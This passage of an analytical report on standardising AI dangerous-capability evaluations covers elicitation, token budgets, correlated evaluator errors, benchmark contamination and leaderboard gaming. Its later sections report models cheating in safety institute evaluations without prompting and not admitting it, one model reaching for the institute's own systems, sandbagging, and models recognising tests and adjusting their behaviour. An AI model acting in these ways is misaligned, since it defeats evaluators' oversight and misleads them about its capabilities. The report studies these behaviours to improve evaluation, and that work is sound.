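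The arrangement also creates a legitimacy problem. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argued that AI evaluations already borrow the authority of formal standards without following the procedures that justify it. People see a standard as a neutral agreement among experts, but evaluations often come from one company or research group, with no deliberation and little concern about conflicts of interest. If a formal standard leaves the tasks to a specification from an industry group, a model could pass an officially approved process whose most important part was written by an association its developer belongs to. Leaving the tasks to a government institute would be safer, but a small team there would still make decisions the committee had never discussed.

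Formal standards may also have limited effect on the most advanced models. One person who had written an earlier report on AI standards commented on the post by O'Keefe and colleagues that it is hard to influence the leading companies through standards. Standards mostly spread good practice from those companies to everyone else. This is useful if the danger comes from careless developers who lag behind, but a new dangerous capability is likely to appear first in one of the leading models.

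### Too early or too late

Starting sooner might make up for the slowness of formal standards, but early standards have their own problems. *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors* (Greenstein, 1994), a review of research on computer and telephone networks, explains that the first people to adopt a technology have a disproportionate influence on what everyone uses later. Once many others have invested in the same design, changing it becomes very expensive, even if it no longer suits them.

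Greenstein took one of his examples from the economist Paul David, who studied how typewriter manufacturers, typing schools and early typists settled on the QWERTY keyboard without a common plan. David thought people had got stuck with an inferior design, but other economists have disputed that the main alternative was better. The timing problem applies to standards in general, whichever keyboard was better. A standard-setter has most influence before people commit to one approach, which is also when it knows least about which approach is best.

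One option is to delay choosing a standard, let institutes try different evaluation methods, and compare how well those methods predict what models do in practice. How long to wait depends on how quickly the research produces answers and on what happens in the meantime. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can't wait very long, because developers keep releasing models and someone has to decide on safeguards for each one.

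Calls for patience can also benefit the companies that would be regulated. Abdu and Jacobs discussed testimony to the US Senate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with that for aircraft and cars. They read this as an argument for delaying regulation and putting industry expertise at the centre. In the passage they quote, Amodei asks for money for research on measurement, not for a delay. Still, a government that accepted his comparison could easily decide to do the research first and regulate later.

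Evaluations may not get locked in as firmly as keyboard layouts do. Changing a keyboard layout means retraining millions of typists, while OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified with an announcement and dropped its successor five months later. Researchers lose a series of comparable results when this happens, but they don't have to replace any equipment. Abdu and Jacobs quote the researchers Will Orr and Edward Kang, who consider standards such as benchmarks resistant to change. The history of SWE-bench suggests that a voluntary test can be fairly easy to abandon. A test required by law would be much harder to drop, and a company whose model does well on it would have a reason to defend it.

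### The trouble with certified versions

FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that encrypts data), shows how a binding standard can get in the way of safety. US federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive information. A laboratory tests a particular version of a module, and a validation programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart issues a certificate for that version.

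When someone discovers a security flaw in a validated module, the vendor may be able to fix it within days, but the certificate covers only the flawed version. Until the new version is validated, an agency has to choose between certified software that it knows is vulnerable and repaired software without a certificate. This gives agencies a reason to keep using weak encryption, which the rule is meant to keep out of government.

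Approval can cause delays even when the standard is up to date, because it applies to one version of a product that keeps changing. AI models also change often, and participants in the study by Roberts and Ziosi worried that a certificate for a language model might lose its value soon after being issued. They suggested that certifying the developer might work better. An institute would then check whether the developer has a sound process for testing each update, and the developer could repair a weak safeguard without losing its certificate.

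But a developer can have an excellent process and still release a model with a new dangerous capability. A regulator could use both kinds of approval, requiring a full evaluation for each major model and offering a quick route for updates that only repair safeguards. Someone would still have to judge which updates are minor, because a small change to the harness can make a model much more capable.

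### Revising the standard every year

Paskov and colleagues accept much of the argument about speed. They think standards for evaluations are insufficient on their own, and potentially harmful, unless they are adaptive, meaning that they can anticipate changes in technology, risks and the environment, and adjust to them quickly. The European taskforce they proposed, a standing group of independent researchers, would do this work continuously and publish new standards regularly, "such as every twelve months or by qualified alert". A qualified alert is the AI Act's term for a warning about systemic risk from its scientific panel of independent experts.

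The taskforce would sit within either that panel or the Act's advisory forum. The panel would exclude members with ties to industry, while the forum could include industry experts. CEN is a permanent member of the forum, which would give the taskforce a link to international standards. In either place, the taskforce would keep a list of risks up to date, describe experiments that could show whether each risk is present, and approve third-party evaluators. It would also identify evaluations for which standards do not improve safety, since a body set up to write standards might otherwise write them for everything.

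A yearly schedule would be better than 18 to 36 months, but still too slow for some tests. Epoch released its corrected Tier 4 problems in June 2026, and models had saturated them by September. If the next edition had to wait until June 2027, evaluators would spend about nine months with a test that couldn't distinguish between the best models. An alert could bring the revision forward, but the alerts in the Act concern dangerous models, and a test can stop being useful without any model causing alarm. The taskforce could also let test results trigger a revision, for example when a model solves 80% of the tasks or an audit finds many faulty ones. It would need a reserve of harder tasks, since writing and checking them takes time.

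Paskov and colleagues warned that the taskforce might not be able to pay enough to attract good people, and that the need for consensus and conflict-of-interest rules could make it as slow as the bodies it was meant to outpace. They suggested giving it the authority to design its own procedures. They also worried that extra procedures could discourage new evaluators and leave existing ones less time to experiment, and that official standards could create a false sense of security. Their working paper does not test whether the taskforce would avoid these problems, and they acknowledge that evidence in this field is sparse.

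O'Keefe and colleagues similarly suggested a new standards body that could start or update standards very quickly. It would combine technical requirements with requirements for the developer's organisation as a whole, so that a developer couldn't conclude that its system was safe just because it had completed a checklist. They expected that improving the existing bodies or building a new one would take several years. A body that can revise standards quickly therefore has to be set up well before anyone needs an urgent revision.

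Frequent revision also makes a standard less useful. Greenstein noted that engineers stop relying on a standard if a committee has to amend it too often. He was writing about telephone and computer equipment, which has to fit together. Evaluations don't have to fit together, so two institutes can use different editions and both get a result. But they can't easily compare the results, and comparison was one of the main reasons for having a common test.

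The hospital evaluation shows how comparing scores from different versions of a test can mislead. In the original test, the model solved 19 of the 20 tasks from the first two steps of the attack and 5 of the 20 from the last two. Suppose the institute replaces the first 20 tasks with harder ones and keeps the other 20, and a new model solves 9 of the new tasks and 15 of the old ones. Both models score 24 out of 40, or 60%, but the new one solved three times as many of the 20 tasks that were in both tests.

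The revision also makes the threshold harder to reach. The old model would have to solve at least 15 of the 20 harder tasks to get half marks on the new edition. If it solved only 8, it would score 13 out of 40 and no longer qualify for stronger safeguards, although it would be just as useful to a criminal as before. Anyone who changes the tasks therefore has to reconsider the threshold too.

The institute can reduce the problem by running several models on both editions and working out how the scores correspond. Keeping some tasks from one edition to the next also helps, as long as the tasks haven't leaked into training data. Both methods cost money, and the institute can run old models on new tasks only while their developers still make them available.

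## How a fixed procedure can miss what a model can do

Even a test with up-to-date tasks can miss a capability that a model has. Solving a capture-the-flag challenge shows that a model has the skill, but a model that fails may either lack the skill or have been given a bad prompt, too few tools or too little time. The second case is called under-elicitation. A developer can cause it on purpose to get a low score, but it also happens when everyone is honest and follows the rules. A fixed protocol makes it more likely because its writers choose the test conditions before they have seen the model.

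### How an honest test goes wrong

Suppose a standard fixed every detail of the hospital evaluation a year ago, and an institute now runs it on a new model. The prompt suited last year's models, but the new one misreads the required format and loses points. The new model might also refuse some tasks because they sound criminal, and a protocol that covers only the public version would count those refusals as inability. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with known tricks or a little further training. The forum therefore recommends keeping a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions just for testing.

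The harness can also hide a capability. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness dropped GPT-5.6 Sol's early discoveries. In a test of a long attack, the same flaw could make a model fail later steps that it could otherwise complete. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model can also fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools that come out after the model's release. The Forum suggests leaving a safety margin or treating results as valid for a limited time.

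The number of attempts is the easiest of these conditions to analyse. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of capturing a particular flag on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 59 | 95% |

If a model succeeded at a task in 5% of attempts, a protocol with ten attempts would miss this capability 60% of the time. An evaluator would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, or 299 if the model succeeded only 1% of the time.

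More attempts don't always help, because two models with the same average success rate can be capable of solving very different numbers of tasks. A model with a 5% chance on each of the forty hospital tasks will solve about 16 of them given ten attempts at each, and about 37 given fifty. A model that always solves two of the tasks and never solves the other 38 also averages 5%, but it will still have solved only two after fifty attempts. Evaluators can tell the two models apart only if they record each task's results separately.

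The realistic number of attempts depends on the threat model. A criminal can practise freely on a copy of a hospital's software, but a few failures on the live network may set off an alarm, so a test that allows fifty attempts would exaggerate the danger there.

### The effect of the computing budget

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and evaluators usually stop a model after a set number of them. A low limit used to matter little, since models that hadn't solved a task early rarely solved it later. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that this changed with models released since November 2025. UK AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tests with unusually large budgets, 50 million tokens per attempt at UK AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Recent models could make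 good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens but not with a limit of 10 million.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would show about 17%. If stronger safeguards were required at 20%, the model would appear not to need them.

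UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published a few months later, extended the work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. The researchers raised the token budget and measured how often and how consistently models succeeded, how many tokens they used, and how hard a task they could complete. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on two software engineering benchmarks. On mathematics and academic tasks, the gain was about 22%.

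The token budget had a particularly large effect on time horizons. UK AISI used a stricter version of METR's measure, the length of task on which a model has an 80% chance of success. For the best models on cyber tasks, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. If a government required extra safeguards for models with time horizons of eight hours or more, the token limit alone would determine whether these models needed them. The 14-hour figure is rough, since the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours.

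The estimates depend so much on the token budget because longer tasks need more tokens. In UK AISI's data, a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. A week's work would need billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for a serious attack. UK AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

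A low token limit can also make progress look slower, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, UK AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons appeared to double every four months at the lower limit, they would appear to double every two and a half months at the higher one.

### No single budget suits every test

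A standard could require a very large budget, but the right size varies a lot between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind part of this work, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five runs on each task under each of two conditions. The model could try again in both conditions, but was told whether its answer was right in only one.

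| Benchmark | Typical token budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

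The software engineering gains here are much smaller than the 25% above because many published tests already allow far more than 1 million tokens. On HealthBench, even a budget more than 600 times larger hardly helped. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. The first two gains are uncertain, because the spread around each average is almost as large as the average, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

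Evaluators also have to decide whether to use the budget for one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the effect of dividing the largest budget between ten attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average share of questions that models got right at least once rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse because each attempt was too short. A rule that required ten short attempts would therefore raise some models' scores but lower others.

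Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. In the hospital attack, the criminal would usually know whether he had got into the network, so a test without feedback would underestimate what he could do. But someone following a model's advice in a biology laboratory might wait weeks to find out that a step had failed.

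UK AISI itself set a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to keep its cyber time horizons comparable, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The institute said in May that without the limit, models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. The cap kept an ageing set of tasks useful for comparing models, though UK AISI noted that two models solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with the cap. A fixed cap is a reasonable way to follow a trend, but anyone who took the capped figures for the most a model could do would badly underestimate it.

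### When every evaluator misses the same thing

If every institute uses the same protocol, they all have the same blind spots. Suppose three institutes test a model that has a dangerous capability, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they all run the same test and the errors come from a flaw in that test, the chance could be as high as 30%, because whenever one institute misses the capability, the others do too.

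Repeating the same test helps when the first test missed a capability through bad luck. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, an institute that gives it ten attempts will miss the capability 60% of the time. Three institutes that each give it ten attempts will all miss it 21% of the time, though a single institute could achieve the same with thirty attempts. Repetition can't remove errors such as a missing tool or a prompt that always makes the model refuse, so those require different tests.

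The 2.7% figure is too low, though, because real evaluators are not independent. Many of them use Inspect and read the same advice on elicitation, and a developer may give them all the same limited access. Some capabilities are also hard for anyone to find. Suppose one dangerous capability in five is so well hidden that each institute misses it 90% of the time, while each misses the others 15% of the time. Each institute still misses 30% overall, but all three miss the same capability about 15% of the time, more than five times the rate for independent errors. Using different methods would halve the failures in this case, which is valuable but a much smaller improvement than a fall to 2.7%.

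The benefit also depends on what a regulator does when the institutes disagree. A regulator that went with the majority would miss the capability 22% of the time, even if the institutes' errors were independent. One well-documented success should normally outweigh two failures, since the failures may come from poor elicitation. But if each institute had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless model, at least one of the three would do so 14% of the time. Someone would therefore have to check the evidence for any reported success, which is easier for a flag captured in a hacking test than for an expert's impression of a conversation.

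The research on token budgets is an example of useful variety in testing. UK AISI and Irregular used different private tasks, and one limited its models by tokens while the other limited them by turns. Both found that newer models gained more from large budgets. Their agreement is more convincing than if Irregular had repeated UK AISI's test. UK AISI also mentioned METR results suggesting that the pattern may not hold for all software engineering tasks, which a common set of cyber tasks would not have revealed.

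### The cost to evaluators

Mandatory procedures might also leave evaluators little time to develop new methods. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some evaluations of advanced models now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and that evaluators have less time to run them because developers release models so quickly.

Requiring a fixed number of runs can waste much of the testing effort. UK AISI's optstop software keeps testing where results are still uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper on the method, describes trials with 200 questions, each repeated ten times, for a total of 2,000 runs. The software made 57% to 97% of those runs unnecessary without changing the overall conclusions. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues likewise argue in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that benchmarks of a fixed size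 either waste computing power or give unreliable results. A standard could avoid this waste by requiring a certain precision instead of a fixed number of runs.

The trials of optstop used public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and writing, where a rare success matters little. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, one success in several hundred attempts might be what the evaluation is meant to find. UK AISI recognised this and made the software collect more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Stopping early also doesn't correct under-elicitation. If a bad prompt makes a model fail every time, the software will quickly produce a precise estimate that understates what the model can do.

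These results show that badly written requirements can waste computing power. They don't measure how much staff time a legal requirement would take, or whether evaluators would otherwise spend that time inventing better tests. A requirement could even leave them more time for this, since shared software has already saved evaluators work. A short mandatory test that runs automatically might take an institute a day, while having to repeat a human uplift study for every model could keep the same team busy for months. New methods can also come from outside the institutes that run the mandatory tests. In November 2024, for example, UK AISI launched a bounty for new evaluations and agent harnesses.

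A long list of compulsory tests would hurt small evaluators most. NAAIMES acknowledges that third-party evaluators are often short of resources, but it leaves open what they should prioritise and whether it is good practice to run a version of an evaluation that uses less computing power. According to UK AISI's summary, France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, has suggested that evaluators first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light testing to see whether a deeper look is worthwhile. This is a sensible way to save money, but it is risky with newer models because a light test usually has a small token budget and may miss what a longer test would find.

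### Fixing the grading and leaving the elicitation free

The best reply to these objections is that a standard can specify how evaluators judge a model's answers without specifying how they obtain them. NAAIMES recommends this approach to evaluators who want to know what a model can do.

We can test this advice on the model with a 5% chance of success per attempt. Suppose two institutes agree that an attempt succeeds only if the model submits the correct flag, but one gives the model ten attempts and the other gives it fifty. The first has a 40% chance of seeing a success and the second has a 92% chance. Common grading ensures that both institutes mean the same thing by a success, but it doesn't prevent the first from missing one.

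The number of attempts also involves both elicitation and grading, because letting the model try again is elicitation and counting a task as solved after one success in ten is grading. A standard that fixed that rule to make grading comparable would also fix part of the elicitation. It would be better to fix what counts as a success on a single attempt and have evaluators record the number of attempts and successes on each task. A reader who sees 3 successes in 60 attempts can estimate the chance of at least one success in ten or fifty attempts. Zero successes in ten attempts is much less informative, because a model with a 26% success rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time.

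The distinction has some support from industry. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers use the same prompting techniques on both models when comparing a new model with an older one. For tests of whether a model could remove a specific obstacle to serious harm, it recommends matching the elicitation to what realistic attackers could achieve with their resources.

The two purposes are harder to keep apart in practice. The forum also says a developer can show that a new model's risk is acceptable by showing that it is less capable than an older model already judged safe. The comparison then determines a safety decision. If both models have a small token budget, the new one may look no better than the old one, even though it would be far ahead with a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models under the same protocol over a wide range of budgets. This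 keeps the conditions equal without relying on a single budget that may favour the older model.

Free elicitation requires more tasks than a fixed prompt does, because evaluators have to set some aside for adjusting their prompts. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. An institute with only forty hospital tasks would have between 8 and 12 left for the final score. With ten tasks, each one is worth ten percentage points, so a single lucky success could determine whether a model reaches a threshold of half the tasks.

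### Could a minimum effort replace a fixed protocol?

A standard could set a minimum effort and let evaluators do more. For example, it might require at least 59 attempts at each task, which gives an evaluator a 95% chance of seeing at least one success if the model succeeds 5% of the time. UK AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so 59 attempts at each of the forty hospital tasks would cost about $23,600, compared with $4,000 for ten attempts at each. Staff time would be extra, but a government institute can afford the computing power for more than ten attempts.

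A fixed minimum goes out of date just as a fixed protocol does. A token budget that seemed generous in mid-2025 might be far too small for models released a few months later. The largest useful token budget grows over time, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Evaluators who are short of time may well do only the minimum.

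A standard could avoid this problem by requiring evaluators to keep raising the computing budget until the score stops improving. The minimum budget would then change with each new model, and the evaluator would choose the prompts and tools. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether extra computing power still lets a model solve harder tasks.

But sometimes the score keeps improving. McFadyen and colleagues counted growth as weak if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that measure, all ten models tested on UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. An evaluator following the rule would have to continue testing until the money ran out. The standard would therefore need a spending limit, and any score still rising at that limit would count as a lower bound on what the model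 can do.

Irregular has proposed another way to choose the budget, based on the cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes). At $10 per attempt and a 5% success rate, each success costs $200. This cost falls as a larger budget allows more successes, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that would fail anyway. The lowest point is a good guide to what an attack would cost someone who wants value for money. But a well-funded attacker might pay ten times as much for a success on a harder target, so stopping at that budget is a poor way to find a model's limits.

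A score that has stopped rising can also understate what a model can do. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. More tokens wouldn't have helped much, but a different prompt or a fresh start might have. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness throughout and describe their results as a lower bound.

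Effort spent on prompts and tools is much harder to specify than the number of attempts or tokens. A rule requiring two weeks of work would treat a skilled team and a careless one alike. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, listed how to measure this effort as an open question when it invited proposals for research on evaluations in early 2025.

Evaluators could check their set-up by reproducing a model's published scores on a few public benchmarks before they run their private tests. NAAIMES already recommends a similar comparison to detect faulty copies of a model. If an institute gets 60% where others get 85%, it should look for a problem in its own set-up before concluding anything about dangerous capabilities. Matching the published scores would not prove that the elicitation is good enough for cyberattacks or biology, where the useful prompts and tools may be quite different.

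## How developers and models adapt to a known test

A test can go wrong even when everyone involved is honest. A known test has the further problem that developers can prepare for it. Recent models sometimes recognise that they are being tested or try to cheat, even when nobody has asked them to.

### Goodhart's law

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s, he observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

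Treating a test score as a sum, S = C + T, shows why this happens. C is the capability of interest, and T is everything else that affects the score on that particular test, including luck, familiarity with the questions and a poor choice of prompts.

Suppose a developer wants ten more points. Each point of C costs £1 million in research and computing, while each point of T costs £10,000, up to a maximum of eight. The cheapest plan is to buy eight points of T for £80,000 and two of C for £2 million. Outsiders see a ten-point improvement, but the model has improved by only two. Before anyone cared about the score, T was mostly noise and the score was a decent guide to C.

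If a model's score is the sum of its capability (C) and a part that doesn't reflect capability (T), T can grow without any bad intent. Suppose C and T are independent and follow bell curves of equal width across models. A model that scores 20 points above average will then, on average, be only 10 points above average in capability, so choosing the top scorer partly selects for luck. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, one of four types that *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies to AI testing. The other three occur when the link between score and goal breaks down at extreme values, when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal, and when someone with different aims exploits the measure.

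Developers want T to be high on ordinary benchmarks, but on a dangerous-capability evaluation they may want it to be low, to avoid the consequences of a high score. They can lower T without making the product worse, while lowering C would usually hurt the product, since the skills that help a criminal break into a hospital's network also help a security team protect it.

### When developers want a high score

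The simplest way to raise a model's test score is to train it on the test questions, which researchers call contamination. This can also happen by accident, when a developer collects training text from the internet that includes a published test.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers trained one copy on 15,000 ordinary examples and another on about 10,000 ordinary examples plus repeated questions from six benchmarks. The first copy averaged 42.5% across the six benchmarks, and the second averaged 53.3%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, averaged 61.2%, but it needed nearly 90 times as many examples as the copy trained on benchmark questions.

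Nobody knows how well such results carry over to the largest models. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) examined the question more systematically, but its largest model had only 344 million parameters. In those experiments, further training on fresh data reduced the effect of contamination, and scores that came from memory were fragile. For example, changing how randomly the model chose its words helped separate memorised answers from real ability.

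Newer evidence comes from released models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of this text was in the input. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the reference answer.

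Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test. One of the programs it wrote out contained a typing error from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. Marking every leaked question wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points.

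The adjustment is harsh because ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway, so its adjusted HumanEval score of 3.7% is not an estimate of its programming ability. But the reversal in the ranking shows why extreme values of T matter. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which formalises the problem, choosing the highest scores still finds good candidates if very large gaps between score and goal are rare enough. If such gaps are common compared with very high capability, choosing still higher scores stops helping and can lead to worse candidates.

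*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports how finished models perform on MaxxBench, a benchmark that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks and updates the answers to match. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may be somewhat harder, so prior exposure to the original tasks may explain only part of these drops.

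In another test, the researchers looked for signs that a model knew rules that appear only in the hidden grading software. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated all four ranges that the software checks. It mentioned hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these mentions, and a model might guess some of the rules, but the increase is hard to explain by guessing alone.

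Developers can also raise T by choosing which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test many versions and publish only the best score. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4.

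To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained several places by luck. Many of the researchers, including both lead authors, worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The test is fairly easy to interpret despite this conflict of interest, but it involved only one pair of copies.

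Most of this evidence concerns ordinary benchmarks. If contamination affected a dangerous-capability evaluation in the same way, the model would look more dangerous than it is. That could lead to unnecessary safeguards, which is a less serious mistake than missing a real danger.

### When developers want a low score

There is much less evidence about developers deliberately lowering scores. Reports of benchmark gaming come from real models on public leaderboards, while most of the evidence on lowered scores comes from arguments about incentives and from staged experiments. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that developers could train a model to underperform to make it look less capable of something dangerous, but it leaves the problem out of its scope.

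The shortage of known cases doesn't show that deliberately low scores are rare. Testers can use new questions to catch a model that scores suspiciously well on an old test, but a low score looks the same whether the model can't do the task or the tester made little effort. A developer can also get a low score by choosing a weak harness.

Training a model on the test items would be a more active deception. The table shows hypothetical results for three copies of the hospital evaluation's model, which originally solved 24 of the 40 tasks. The fresh tasks are as difficult as the original 40 and follow the same threat model.

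| What the developer did | Solved, of 40 known tasks | Solved, of 40 fresh tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing special | 24 | 24 |
| Trained the model to solve the known tasks | 36 | 24 |
| Trained the model to fail the known tasks | 8 | 24 |

The third copy would escape the safeguards that the institute requires for models that solve half the tasks, although it would be just as useful to a criminal. Fresh tasks expose manipulation whether it raises or lowers the score. But they wouldn't help if the developer had trained the model to fail at network intrusion in general. The model would then score low on both the original and the fresh tasks, and the institute would have to find out whether the skill was gone or only suppressed.

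Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, whether the developer or the model is responsible. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a paper from UK AISI, describes a game in which one team prepared five models and another tried to identify which were underperforming. Even when the auditors could train the models themselves, they misclassified three of the five. Random guessing would do at least that badly half the time, so the result is weak evidence of the exact error rate, but it gives no reason to trust that auditors would notice sandbagging.

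A regulator could look for suspicious patterns in a model's scores. A model that does very well at programming but very badly at related cyber tasks deserves a closer look, and so does one that scores just below a threshold for a dangerous capability. Neither pattern proves that the low score is misleading, because the developer may have deliberately removed the dangerous skill, which is what the regulator wants.

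### When models cheat or recognise the test

Models can also distort results without their developers' help. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it examined sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations without being prompted to. UK AISI defines cheating much as METR does.

The middle column of the next table gives the rates from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The last column is a calculation that assumes each attempt at a task carries the same independent risk.

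| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Chance of at least one attempt to cheat in ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 61% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 56% |

The figures in the last column are rough, because cheating is probably more common on some tasks than on others. But they show that each extra attempt gives a model another chance to produce a false success. An evaluator who counts the best of ten attempts therefore needs to check how the model got its flag.

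UK AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. A model's written reasoning may not reveal cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in question in 87% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of anything unauthorised in 40%. UK AISI uses a second model to search for cheating, and its staff also review the records by hand. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating affected its published results. It treats the measured rates of cheating as lower bounds because the automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

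Cheating can also cause harm outside the test. UK AISI once set a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but UK AISI thinks it could have succeeded against weaker security. Checking for cheating also slows evaluators down, and in the worst case cheating can invalidate a result, as it largely did for METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

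UK AISI found no clear trend in the rate of cheating as models became more capable, and thinks the developer's training methods strongly influence it. The cheating happened in the institute's own evaluations, so it isn't unique to official standards. A standard could help by requiring every evaluator to review the records of successful runs.

A model that behaves better whenever it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Neo Research, a private laboratory in Singapore, placed models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of recognising the test and adjusting its responses, and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39%. These figures come from one laboratory and one family of scenarios, so they may not apply to other tests.

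Evaluations can measure what models tend to do as well as what they can do. In a test of what a model can do, recognising the test is harmful only if the model then holds back. It is hard to keep a model from recognising a test. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was, despite some initial countermeasures. A published standard test would probably be even easier to recognise, because descriptions of it would end up in training data.

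### What happened with car emissions

From the 1990s, European regulators measured the emissions of new cars on the New European Driving Cycle, a laboratory test in which a car on rollers followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. Every manufacturer knew the pattern to the second and had decades of practice with it.

In this case, C is how clean the car is on the road, and T is whatever makes it look cleaner in the laboratory. Much of T was legal. For example, manufacturers could pump up the tyres and fully charge the battery before the test. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, estimated that new cars' real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by about 8% in 2001 and about 39% in 2017.

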